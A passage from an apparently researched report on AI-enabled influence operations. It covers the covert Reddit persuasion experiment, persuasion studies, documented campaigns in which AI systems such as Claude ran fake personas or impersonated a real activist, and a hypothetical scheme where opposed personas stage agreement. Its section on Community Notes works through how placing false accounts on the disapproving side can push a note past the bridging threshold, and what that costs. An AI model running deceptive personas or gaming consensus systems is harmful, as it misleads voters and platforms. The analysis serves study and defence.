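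*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed an identity in 43% of them, such as a job, a nationality or a history as a survivor of something, and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. It cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in three quarters of the comments, and relied on them more heavily than human commenters did.

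In March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators told the forum's users in late April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company also described it as "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper disappeared from the internet.

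The team defended the study by arguing that earlier experiments had relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being watched, so nobody could say how persuasive AI would be in an ordinary argument. The university's ethics committee had approved the work, and the team said that a team member had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The critics' main objection was that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, let alone to have a machine guess their ethnicity and politics. The moderators also pointed to the forum's own rules. The Decoder reports that the ethics committee issued a formal warning but the university continued to defend the study. It is difficult to see how checking for harm could have dealt with the objection about consent, since even a courteous comment could come from an invented person.

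Ethics aside, we can't tell from the experiment what the invented identities achieved. The three methods differed in what the AI knew about its reader, or in how researchers had trained it, but not in who it claimed to be. The AI decided for itself when to invent a life story. If it did so mainly on personal subjects, and people on that forum change their minds more easily about personal subjects, then the comments with identities would have earned more deltas even if the identities had no effect. Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't work around this, because the archive doesn't record which method or model produced each comment.

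The forum's rules also weaken any test of surprise. Every direct reply to a post has to challenge it, so posters expect disagreement from everyone, whatever group a commenter claims to belong to. Posters have also asked for someone to change their minds, unlike most residents of a town about to vote on a tax.

### How far AI moves opinion without a party

Much larger studies have tested what AI can do by argument alone. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

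The strongest standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinions by about 12 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. Walt's endorsement would be closer to a single written message. Participants who only read 200 words from a model moved by six or seven points. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

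Those figures are several times larger than the average changes in participants' own opinions in Kim's experiment, and no party persona was involved. The quantity of information seems to have made the difference. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which fits the Zurich team's finding that knowing about the author made almost no difference.

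Instructing GPT-4o to use facts led it to make more claims, but the share that fact-checkers rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The falsehoods may have been a side effect of trying to say so much. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The bus company therefore has no obvious need to lie about the buses, and readers who check Walt's figures may find no errors. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

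In related experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, AI systems argued for real candidates. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by around ten points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that roughly a third of the shift remained when researchers contacted participants again weeks later, and that strong partisans moved too. The errors were uneven here too. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that accompanied the paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that such chatbots can spread inaccuracies that favour one side even when instructed to be truthful, because the models have better information on some topics than others.

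As Nature Asia points out, those participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and real campaigns may not get the same results. Paid volunteers will sit through a nine-minute debate with a chatbot, but a resident scrolling through a discussion group can stop reading after Walt's first line. The models are also dated. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer ones against real campaign advertisements and concluded that AI could be a powerful alternative. But Hackenburg's team expected each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model to add only about 1.6 points, and found that changes in later training could matter more.

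A persona might hinder this kind of argument. The AI did best when it used a lot of evidence, but a neighbour who answers a remark about bus fares with twenty statistics sounds like a lobbyist. The Reddit accounts at least show that an AI can cite sources and claim personal experience in the same comment without alienating every reader. Neither body of research has measured how many facts Walt could use before people became suspicious of him.

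### Several voices that come to agree

In the studies so far, each person faced one AI at a time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 British and American participants in a group chat with three AI agents. In some groups, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In others, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them throughout. In a third set, two agents started as supporters, but one switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so the agents converged as Walt and Renee do.

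On factual questions, participants who faced three opponents from the start changed their opinions sooner and by more than those who watched the agents converge. When agreement grew gradually, participants' confidence in their answers rose later but kept rising, and ended higher than in the groups with a single dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. On questions of value, including policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Whether a bus tax is worth paying is partly a question of fact and partly one of value, so it isn't clear which result applies.

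These agents were openly artificial and had no party affiliation. Other recent work on groups of agents is less relevant to the bus tax case. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) formed groups of participants from Chinese universities and AI agents, with up to 75% AI agents, but their task was to agree on descriptions of abstract shapes. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network of up to 100,000 agents to study influence campaigns. Because the audience is also simulated, the study can show how a message might spread but not whether a person would believe it.

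No experiment appears to have tested the full deception, in which AI personas that pass for human start in rival camps and then converge on a proposal in front of people with a real decision to make, or the simpler question of whether a second endorsement from the opposite camp adds anything to the first. Results for single speakers can't answer either question, because people also interpret the agreement itself, and Lee and Lee's participants interpreted it in opposite ways. Watching the agents switch one after another made the case seem stronger to some participants. When an agent switched without explaining why, others suspected that somebody had arranged it.

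## Running opposed personas, and what documented campaigns have done

Some of Lee and Lee's participants became suspicious when an agent changed sides without saying why. An operator who runs Walt and Renee has to avoid raising the same suspicion in people who have read both accounts for months. AI now does much of the work this takes, and operators in many countries already use it to run invented personas. But none of the campaigns that companies, governments and journalists have described clearly used opposed personas to stage an agreement.

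### What the deception asks of an operator

Each persona needs a history that real members of its camp would accept. Walt has to talk about gun rights and town spending the way the town's conservatives do, and complain about the same council members. His views also have to stay consistent. If he called buses a waste of money in April but supports them in September, people will want to know what changed.

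The operator then needs to give each persona a reason from its own politics to end up supporting the tax. Walt's argument about road costs suits a man who has always complained about spending. A sudden concern for families without cars would have made him sound like Renee.

These requirements can conflict. A detailed history makes Walt believable, but every opinion he posts limits what he can plausibly say later. A company that learns in January about a November vote has time to give him suitable opinions, but one that learns in August has to use the personas it already has, and their histories may rule out the endorsement it wants. A stock of ready personas would be useful, and at least one firm seems to have been building one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a user who was preparing more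 than 255 synthetic social media accounts, apparently for later use.

### What AI makes cheaper, and what it doesn't

The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, and a language model can now do much of their work. Meta (2026) reports that every network in its latest account of coordinated inauthentic behaviour used generative AI in some form. One Russian network ran what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", which combined AI-generated photos and videos of the same invented person with supporting biographies or research articles.

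Another Russian-run network, which promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election, used a persona called Ani. She was supposedly a 25-year-old who split her time between Berlin and Yerevan, and she promised honest opinions about Armenia. The network used AI to make videos that matched its profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, mostly skips persona building and instead tries to flood platforms with advertisements.

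AI can also keep track of what a persona has said. Anthropic found people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, using a shared AI agent whose long-term memory files let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts while posing as him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise it wasn't him. This is strong evidence that an AI can stay in character with people who care about politics, but the agent benefited from the contacts' existing trust in the activist, which an invented persona like Walt would have to earn.

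One person can now do the writing for a whole campaign. A single operator in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. An operator in Kenya had Claude write posts, in batches of 50, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. The Kenyan operator had chosen the political messages before using Claude, and used the same method to advertise shops. AI saved labour in both cases, but a human still decided the campaign's purpose.

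Gaining an audience is still hard. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), said that AI helped operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Later cases support him. Most of the content that Anthropic traced drew little or no real engagement, and it reached the most people when state broadcasters carried it.

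Operators can also have far fewer working accounts than they buy. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that ran AI agents on social media, told The New York Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts but that only about 1,000 were operational, according to The Jerusalem Post.

AI also can't shorten the time a persona needs to become known. A model could write a year of Walt's posts in an afternoon, but his neighbours have to read them over the course of a year before his endorsement can surprise anyone. If he becomes an important voice in the debate, somebody may invite him to speak at the public hearing, which a fictional person can't attend.

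### How well language models play partisans

Language models tend to exaggerate when they imitate partisans. Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang (2023) developed a measure of caricature in *CoMPosT* and found that GPT-4 was especially likely to caricature political and marginalised groups. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to rate social and political groups while posing as many different Americans. Its average ratings were close to those in a national survey, but its individual ratings varied less than real people's. A model's conservative personas are therefore likely to be too typical and too similar to one another.

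That would make Walt less convincing to real conservatives, who know that people on their side disagree about plenty of things.

An operator can run a partisan persona on a small language model. Lukasz Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories with Language Models*, tested small models that run on ordinary hardware and found that they could produce coherent political messages in character. The design of the persona explained the models' behaviour better than the choice of model did. This matters for defence because an operator can run a small open model privately, where no AI company can see the prompts or close the account.

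Olejnik also found that personas kept more closely to their ideology, and produced more extreme content, when they had to answer counterarguments. This is a problem for an operator who plans to have a persona change its position. Walt has spent the year arguing with neighbours, and if each argument makes him more rigid, his September endorsement will look out of character.

Other research found the opposite problem. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) had models debate as Republicans and Democrats. The models tended to move towards their built-in leanings, despite instructions to argue from a particular side. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots began to drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Without intervention, Walt and Renee might start agreeing about rent, guns and everything else in June,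 which would make their later agreement less surprising.

The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. Either way, the operator has trouble controlling when a persona changes position and by how much. All five studies tested models that are now old, and none followed a persona for months. Memory files like those in the Iranian case probably make forgetting less of a problem, but they wouldn't necessarily make a persona less of a caricature, because an agent that draws on a year of its own exaggerated posts may keep exaggerating.

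### The Internet Research Agency's rival Americans

The Russian company used its personas in one of the best-known examples of provocation. In May 2016, its Facebook page Heart of Texas advertised a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, its page United Muslims of America advertised a counter-rally there on the same day, and real people attended both.

Its work on the 2016 presidential election was closer to the bus-tax scheme, because personas from rival camps worked towards one result, each giving reasons that suited its own politics. According to special counsel Robert Mueller's 2018 indictment, the company told its staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and support Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Its conservative personas attacked Clinton directly, while some personas posing as Black activists told their followers not to vote, or to vote for Jill Stein of the Green Party.

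The agreement existed mainly in the company's plans, though. The company mostly dealt with these audiences separately, and conservatives didn't need to know that Black activists were turning away from Clinton.

### Campaigns that spoke for one side

Most documented AI campaigns are same-side amplification, in which many fake personas support one position. In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 social media accounts that Russian actors used in an AI-enhanced "bot farm". Many of the accounts posed as Americans and promoted Russian government positions.

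In 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and also decided when an account should like, share or reply to other people's posts, an early example of an AI managing personas as well as writing for them. From Anthropic's description, the personas promoted whatever each client wanted, so their number doesn't mean that they took opposing sides. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) later linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year, presumably this one, to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

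Several cases in Anthropic's 2026 report follow the same pattern on a larger scale. A platform sold by an Istanbul technology company ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. It promoted the prime minister and invented allegations against an opposition politician. The Kenyan operator praised a government minister and said the opposition coalition was falling apart. In each case, both messages helped the government.

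An operation that Anthropic attributed to officials of the United Arab Emirates put more effort into looking independent. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood and published reports under the copied identity of a real Swiss organisation. Its operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, so that material serving one party to Sudan's war would seem to come from local witnesses. Internal documents described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". The bus company also relies on Walt and Renee seeming independent, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the operation's witnesses and influencers posed as political opponents of one another.

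OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the operation behind the data-centre comments. The operators, probably staff at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. They also invented Chinese immigrants to the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. Writing as these immigrants, they contacted a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failures. OpenAI thought using invented immigrants to steer a real influencer was new.

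A complaint may seem to have broad support when a mother and an investor both make it. But readers can't tell from those descriptions which party either speaker belongs to, and OpenAI doesn't describe any of the personas as taking an unexpected position. The operators wanted variety, which is easier to fake than opposition because none of the characters has to change sides.

### Campaigns that spoke for both sides

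Operation Uncle Spam, the China-linked network that OpenAI caught writing posts for and against tariffs, is the clearest AI-era case of an operator provoking both sides of a debate. Other operators have addressed both sides for other reasons.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites, with matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts, to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It repeatedly rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and added a political angle to stories that had none. Anthropic thinks the network supported whichever side was paying. If so, its outlets took opposing sides because they served different customers.

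The same network also produced the closest thing to convergence in these cases. On 11 September 2025, its websites, which looked independent of each other, published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for readers in different regions.

However, they differed mainly by region, and few readers in the United States or Brazil would have expected their local site to oppose the Congolese government's view. Anthropic also did not report any attempt to draw attention to the agreement, which a reader could have noticed only by comparing several obscure websites. The episode still shows that an operator whose outlets have many different political leanings can shift them all at once, which is one of the abilities convergence requires.

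Anthropic linked the stock of more than 255 accounts to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas posing as supporters or opponents of the Iranian government. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, had reported in 2023 that S2T offered fake accounts for getting into private chat groups. The opposed personas may therefore have had a different purpose, to gain each camp's trust and spy on it, in which case they didn't need to interact with each other. Anthropic closed the user's Claude account while the project was still a pilot.

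*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, described the agent-run campaigns linked to Iran, China and Israeli firms as crude. The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download, and in most cases had turned off the safeguards against such use. The Israeli news site Walla's summary of the investigation, *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), adds that the Iranian network posed as American citizens. The reporters' sources said that the agents tried to sway opinions and "inflame issues", which would fit either provocation or one-sided persuasion. There isn't enough public detail to classify the Iranian and Chinese networks as either with confidence.

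The purpose of IntelEye's accounts is disputed. According to The Jerusalem Post, they published content both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. The investigation treated this as an attempt to manipulate political debate. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company doesn't run influence campaigns and had been doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posts on both sides could fit either a test of the agents' range or a campaign to stir up conflict. Neither explanation involves the two sets of accounts coming to agree.

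### False fronts

Some operators put less effort into personas that look like ordinary people and more into institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that operators in Russia promoted with ChatGPT. Its main product was an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

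The institute's list of experts included Francis Fukuyama, a prominent defender of liberal democracy, and Noam Chomsky, one of the best-known critics of American foreign policy. A think tank that could attract both men might look politically neutral. OpenAI explains the list only as an attempt to manufacture authority, and reports no attempt to show the two men agreeing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes two more cases, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operatives behind Dark Clark set up a research centre that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local people, who seem to have done the research in good faith without knowing who employed them. The operatives mainly tried to damage Ukraine's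 reputation, and their fake leaked documents spread far enough to prompt official denials.

In the second case, operators in Iran pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen real publications. In both cases, the operators gained credibility from people who didn't know about the deception. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The bus company might likewise reach more people with one article in the local paper than with months of Walt's posts.

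Other fronts imitate the evidence people use to check a claim. In one Russian operation that Anthropic described, a former editor at the state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write stories that then appeared across several Russian and Moldovan outlets, as though each had confirmed them. The bus company also needs its sources to look independent when they aren't, but these outlets were friendly to Moscow, so readers would hardly expect them to disagree with it.

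Meta found another Russian network that combined influence campaigns with opinion polling. It asked people leading questions and then advertised the results as statistics. In Moldova it did this under the name of a fictitious research institute. A bogus poll can create the impression of public agreement without any personas. A table of percentages is also much easier to produce than a year of Walt's opinions, and a council that wants to know whether both parties support the bus tax might find it more persuasive than two residents in a discussion group.

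### No documented convergence

The table sorts these campaigns by how they used their personas or fronts.

| Use | Campaigns |
|---|---|
| Same-side amplification | Doppelganger; the Russian bot farm; the commercial service with over 100 personas; the data-centre campaign; the People's Mojahedin operation; the networks aimed at Armenia, Malaysia, Kenya and Bangladesh; the UAE operation |
| Same-side, mainly through false fronts | The Burke Institute; Dark Clark; Bogus Bylines; the Russian polling network; the Sputnik Moldova operation |
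| Two-sided provocation | The Internet Research Agency; Uncle Spam |
| Both sides for another or a disputed purpose | LKM's news sites; the S2T-linked accounts; IntelEye |
| Not enough public detail | The Iranian and Chinese agent networks |
| Convergence | None |

A campaign counts as true convergence if audiences identify its personas with rival camps, one hidden operator runs them all, and the personas visibly agree on something that serves the operator. Each of these has happened somewhere, but no campaign in the table is known to have combined all three. The Internet Research Agency had rival personas working towards one election result, and LKM had outlets of different political slants under one owner.

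The table's 22 campaigns include no known case of convergence, which is good evidence that it isn't a standard method of large influence operations but can't rule out occasional use. If one operation in five used convergence, and investigators always recognised it, the chance of finding none among 22 would be under 1% (0.8²²). If only one in fifty used it, the chance would be about 64%.

Those figures are also uncertain because the published cases aren't a fair sample. AI companies and platforms choose what to publish, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases. That might make a staged agreement more likely to appear, since it would be novel. But investigators tend to find accounts that behave alike, so they might never notice a pair that argued with each other all year. Anthropic also can't follow an operation once the content leaves Claude, so it could see someone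 writing for two rival personas without learning that the personas later agreed in public.

Operators may have little use for convergence anyway. A foreign government that wants Americans to distrust one another can keep its personas arguing, and a party that wants to look popular can invent more supporters. Staged agreement is most useful to someone who needs a particular decision, such as a council vote on a contract, from people who don't trust each other. That operator is likely to be a company or a local interest group. It might need only two or three accounts, and could run them on a private model or have an employee write the posts by hand. Meta's and OpenAI's investigators publish mostly about networks linked to governments and commercial influence firms, so a scheme this small could run for months and never be documented.

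## Systems that count agreement across political groups

Some platforms use bridging systems, which treat approval from people who usually disagree as a mark of quality and automatically publish or promote whatever receives it. A company with only a few false accounts may not have to persuade any neighbours if such a system counts the accounts' approval. A neighbour who sees Walt and Renee agree may forget who Walt is, suspect a trick or not care, but a bridging system uses only each account's record and acts as soon as a score passes a set threshold.

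The best-known example is Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful.

Suppose a real opponent of the bus tax posts that it will cost each family $400 a year. The bus company wants a note under the post calling that figure misleading. Everyone who read the post would see the note, and many would assume that people on both sides agreed with it. The note might help the company more than anything Walt could say.

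### How the score works

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula at the centre of the system. It predicts the rating that a person will give a note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the average rating across the whole system.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate generously.
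- i_n is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note once the formula has accounted for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software looks for values that bring the predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It uses no labels for people's politics. It puts two people far apart on the viewpoint scale if they keep rating the same notes differently, and in practice the scale mostly follows political orientation.

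A note qualifies for publication if its note term is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second condition, that the note's viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

A graph of one note's ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom, shows why a high note term requires approval from both sides. If the values for the raters stay fixed, scoring the note means fitting a straight line to the points. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the height at the centre, after subtracting μ and the rater terms, is the note term. If only one camp likes the note, the line slopes steeply and its height at the centre stays modest. The penalties add to this effect. Truong and colleagues give a penalty weight of 0.15 for the note term and 0.03 for viewpoints, so the fit attributes approval to shared politics where possible.

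The table shows some cases with two equal camps at −0.5 and 0.5. It uses those penalties, with μ set to 0.17, roughly its value in X's data, and the rater terms set to zero.

| First camp's approval | Second camp's approval | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | 0.55 | −0.36 | Yes |
| 100% | 40% | 0.46 | −0.54 | No, too partisan |
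| 100% | 0% | 0.29 | −0.89 | No |
| 100% | No ratings | 0.35 | −0.86 | No |

In the last row, every rater approves of the note, but it still fails because all the raters come from one camp. Adding more raters from that camp wouldn't make it pass.

### Thirty false approvals

A simpler score shows how an operator could exploit this design. Suppose there are two camps of 50 raters, and a note's score is the lower of the two approval rates. If 80% of the first camp and 20% of the second approve, the score is 20%. If the operator then adds 30 false members to the second camp and they all approve, approval there rises from 10 of 50 to 40 of 80, which raises the score to 50%.

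If the thirty had joined the first camp, the score would have stayed at 20%. An ordinary vote count would be the same in both cases, because 80 of 130 raters approve either way. The bridging rule prevents a one-sided crowd from raising a note's score, but it also gives an operator a reason to put false accounts on the side that dislikes the note.

The Community Notes formula behaves similarly. Under the table's assumptions, the original note has a note term of about 0.29. Thirty false approvals from the first camp raise it to 0.33, and thirty from the second raise it to 0.41, just above the threshold.

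The real system determines an account's position from its past ratings, so an operator can't declare an account conservative. Walt's year of posts about gun rights wouldn't affect his position. The operator also wouldn't need those posts, because an account that only rates notes needs no life story and can't sound like a caricature. This removes much of the work of running a persona.

New accounts have an advantage too. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the software treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their politics. It can't attribute a neutral rater's approval to shared politics, so it assigns more of that approval to the note term.

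### What simulated attacks achieved

Selvam and colleagues tested the formula on a copy of X's public data from January 2025, without touching the live system. Their simulated accounts acquired a range of apparent viewpoints. The researchers then estimated how many coordinated ratings were needed to push each recent note over the threshold.

| Note term before the attack | Notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold |
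|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that accounts can reach the full range of viewpoints found among real raters. The simulated accounts reached a narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be made to qualify with so little effort. The bus company would therefore do better with an accurate but slanted note that had nearly qualified than with an obvious falsehood.

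The researchers estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for the phone plans that ten accounts would need. This estimate covers only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and assumes that nobody else responds, whereas a note that becomes public attracts new ratings and may lose that status. However, the researchers used an approximate method, and a better one might need fewer ratings. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable. Outsiders can check the work using X's public code and data.

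An operator may also want to block a note, such as one that corrects the company's own figures. It doesn't need opposed personas for this, because one side can prevent agreement by withholding its approval. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes of one political slant. Once they made up about 20% of all raters, the software published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes of the opposite slant were unaffected. In less favourable conditions, such as when honest raters were polarised and chose which notes to rate according to their politics, as few as 5% could block nine in ten of the targeted notes.

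The researchers' copy of X's public data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 20% would be roughly 230,000 accounts. The simulation also assumed that bad raters always recognised a helpful note and marked it down. But the company cares about only one note, which may have just a few dozen ratings, so it would need far fewer accounts to supply 20% of them.

Actual attempts to suppress notes have used real people. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, that asked its followers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had become public about three hours after someone proposed it, and it lost that status after about a day. This doesn't prove that the followers caused the change, because ratings from people who never saw the appeal could have contributed. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals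 by that channel and another. Such followers don't pretend to belong to different camps, and the public appeal makes them easier to spot.

### X's safeguards

X checks more than the note term before it publishes a note. Selvam and colleagues describe four protections:

- Software looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously alike, and can discard those ratings or recalculate scores without them.
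- A second calculation leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note's score is too low without them, it must collect more ratings.
- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- X asks a sample of contributors to rate notes and calculates a separate score from their answers. If it differs too much from the main score, X doesn't publish the note.

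The third protection does little against opposed personas, because an operator with accounts on both sides already meets most of the requirement. The first two work best against an operator who uses the same accounts repeatedly. A bus company that needs one note in September leaves less of a pattern than a government that runs accounts for years.

The fourth protection, which X added in response to this research, deals with the problem more directly because the operator can choose which notes its accounts rate but not whom X asks. Selvam and colleagues calculate, using a cost model rather than data from real attacks, that an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts if X asked only 1% of eligible raters about each note. But a smaller sample takes longer to produce enough answers, and Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before notes are published. By then,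 most people who will see a post have already seen it.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving raters unequal influence. The current formula adjusts for each rater's viewpoint and generosity but otherwise weights everyone equally. Their version also weights raters by how well their ratings match the emerging estimates of note quality. In tests on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it reached the current system's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. It also reduced the damage from simulated coordinated attacks. But an operator could have its accounts rate sensibly for months to gain extra influence, then use it on one note.

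Any rule that makes false agreement harder to produce will probably leave more good notes waiting for ratings, and most false claims already go uncorrected by Community Notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found no correction on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterms. In the data Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of all notes were still waiting for more ratings.

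### Meta and TikTok

Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own Community Notes in 2025. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*). Meta is also testing the feature in 16 Latin American countries but doesn't yet publish notes there.

Meta's public rules, *Community Notes*, require contributors to be over 18 and to have an account more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. A contributor's ratings count only after they have submitted ten. A note appears when people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, and its status can change for two weeks before it locks. The number of people who must agree depends on who they are and how often they usually disagree, according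 to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), in which Meta asked the board for guidance.

These rules would slow the bus company if it started in August, but wouldn't stop it if it started in January. Notes also can't appear on private posts or advertisements, so they couldn't appear in a closed town discussion group, though they could appear on a council candidate's public page.

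Outsiders know less about Meta's and TikTok's systems than about X's. Selvam and colleagues say that Meta's core formula is the same type as X's, but Truong and colleagues couldn't test Meta or TikTok directly because neither opens its data or code to researchers. This secrecy makes it harder for an operator to work out where a system places its accounts, and just as hard for anyone outside the company to notice a coordinated group. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Truong and colleagues say it uses X's core algorithm, while Selvam and colleagues name only X and Meta as companies that have disclosed their algorithms.

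### Notes written by AI

AI already writes most of the notes that X publishes. DiResta reports in *Briefing* (2026) that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes that reached "helpful" status in September 2026. In June, the six accounts generated about 240,000 drafts, and raters found about 3,600 of them helpful. X's engineers, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), credit AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the number of helpful notes.

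One operator therefore writes much of what appears as the community's judgement, but this isn't engineered consensus as long as independent people approve the notes. The first proposal for AI writers, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), reserved rating for humans, and X has kept to that. An operator who secretly used AI to run raters on both sides would corrupt the ratings, which give a note its authority no matter who wrote it.

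AI can also help a note win real approval from both camps. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a method in which a language model drafts many versions of a note and another model predicts how a varied group of raters would judge each. Contributors rated the winning versions as more helpful than the best human-written notes. The bus company could use the same method to find wording that both conservatives and progressives accept. It would need no false accounts, and the raters' agreement would be real, but they would be judging only the wording and sources in the note and might not notice what the company had left out.

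*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test on X in which AI-written notes reached "helpful" status less often than human ones (13% compared with 18%), but also reached "not helpful" status less often (1% compared with 4%). The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. X's software penalises notes with fewer ratings, so the AI's lower "helpful" rate may partly reflect timing.

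### Consultations and public comments

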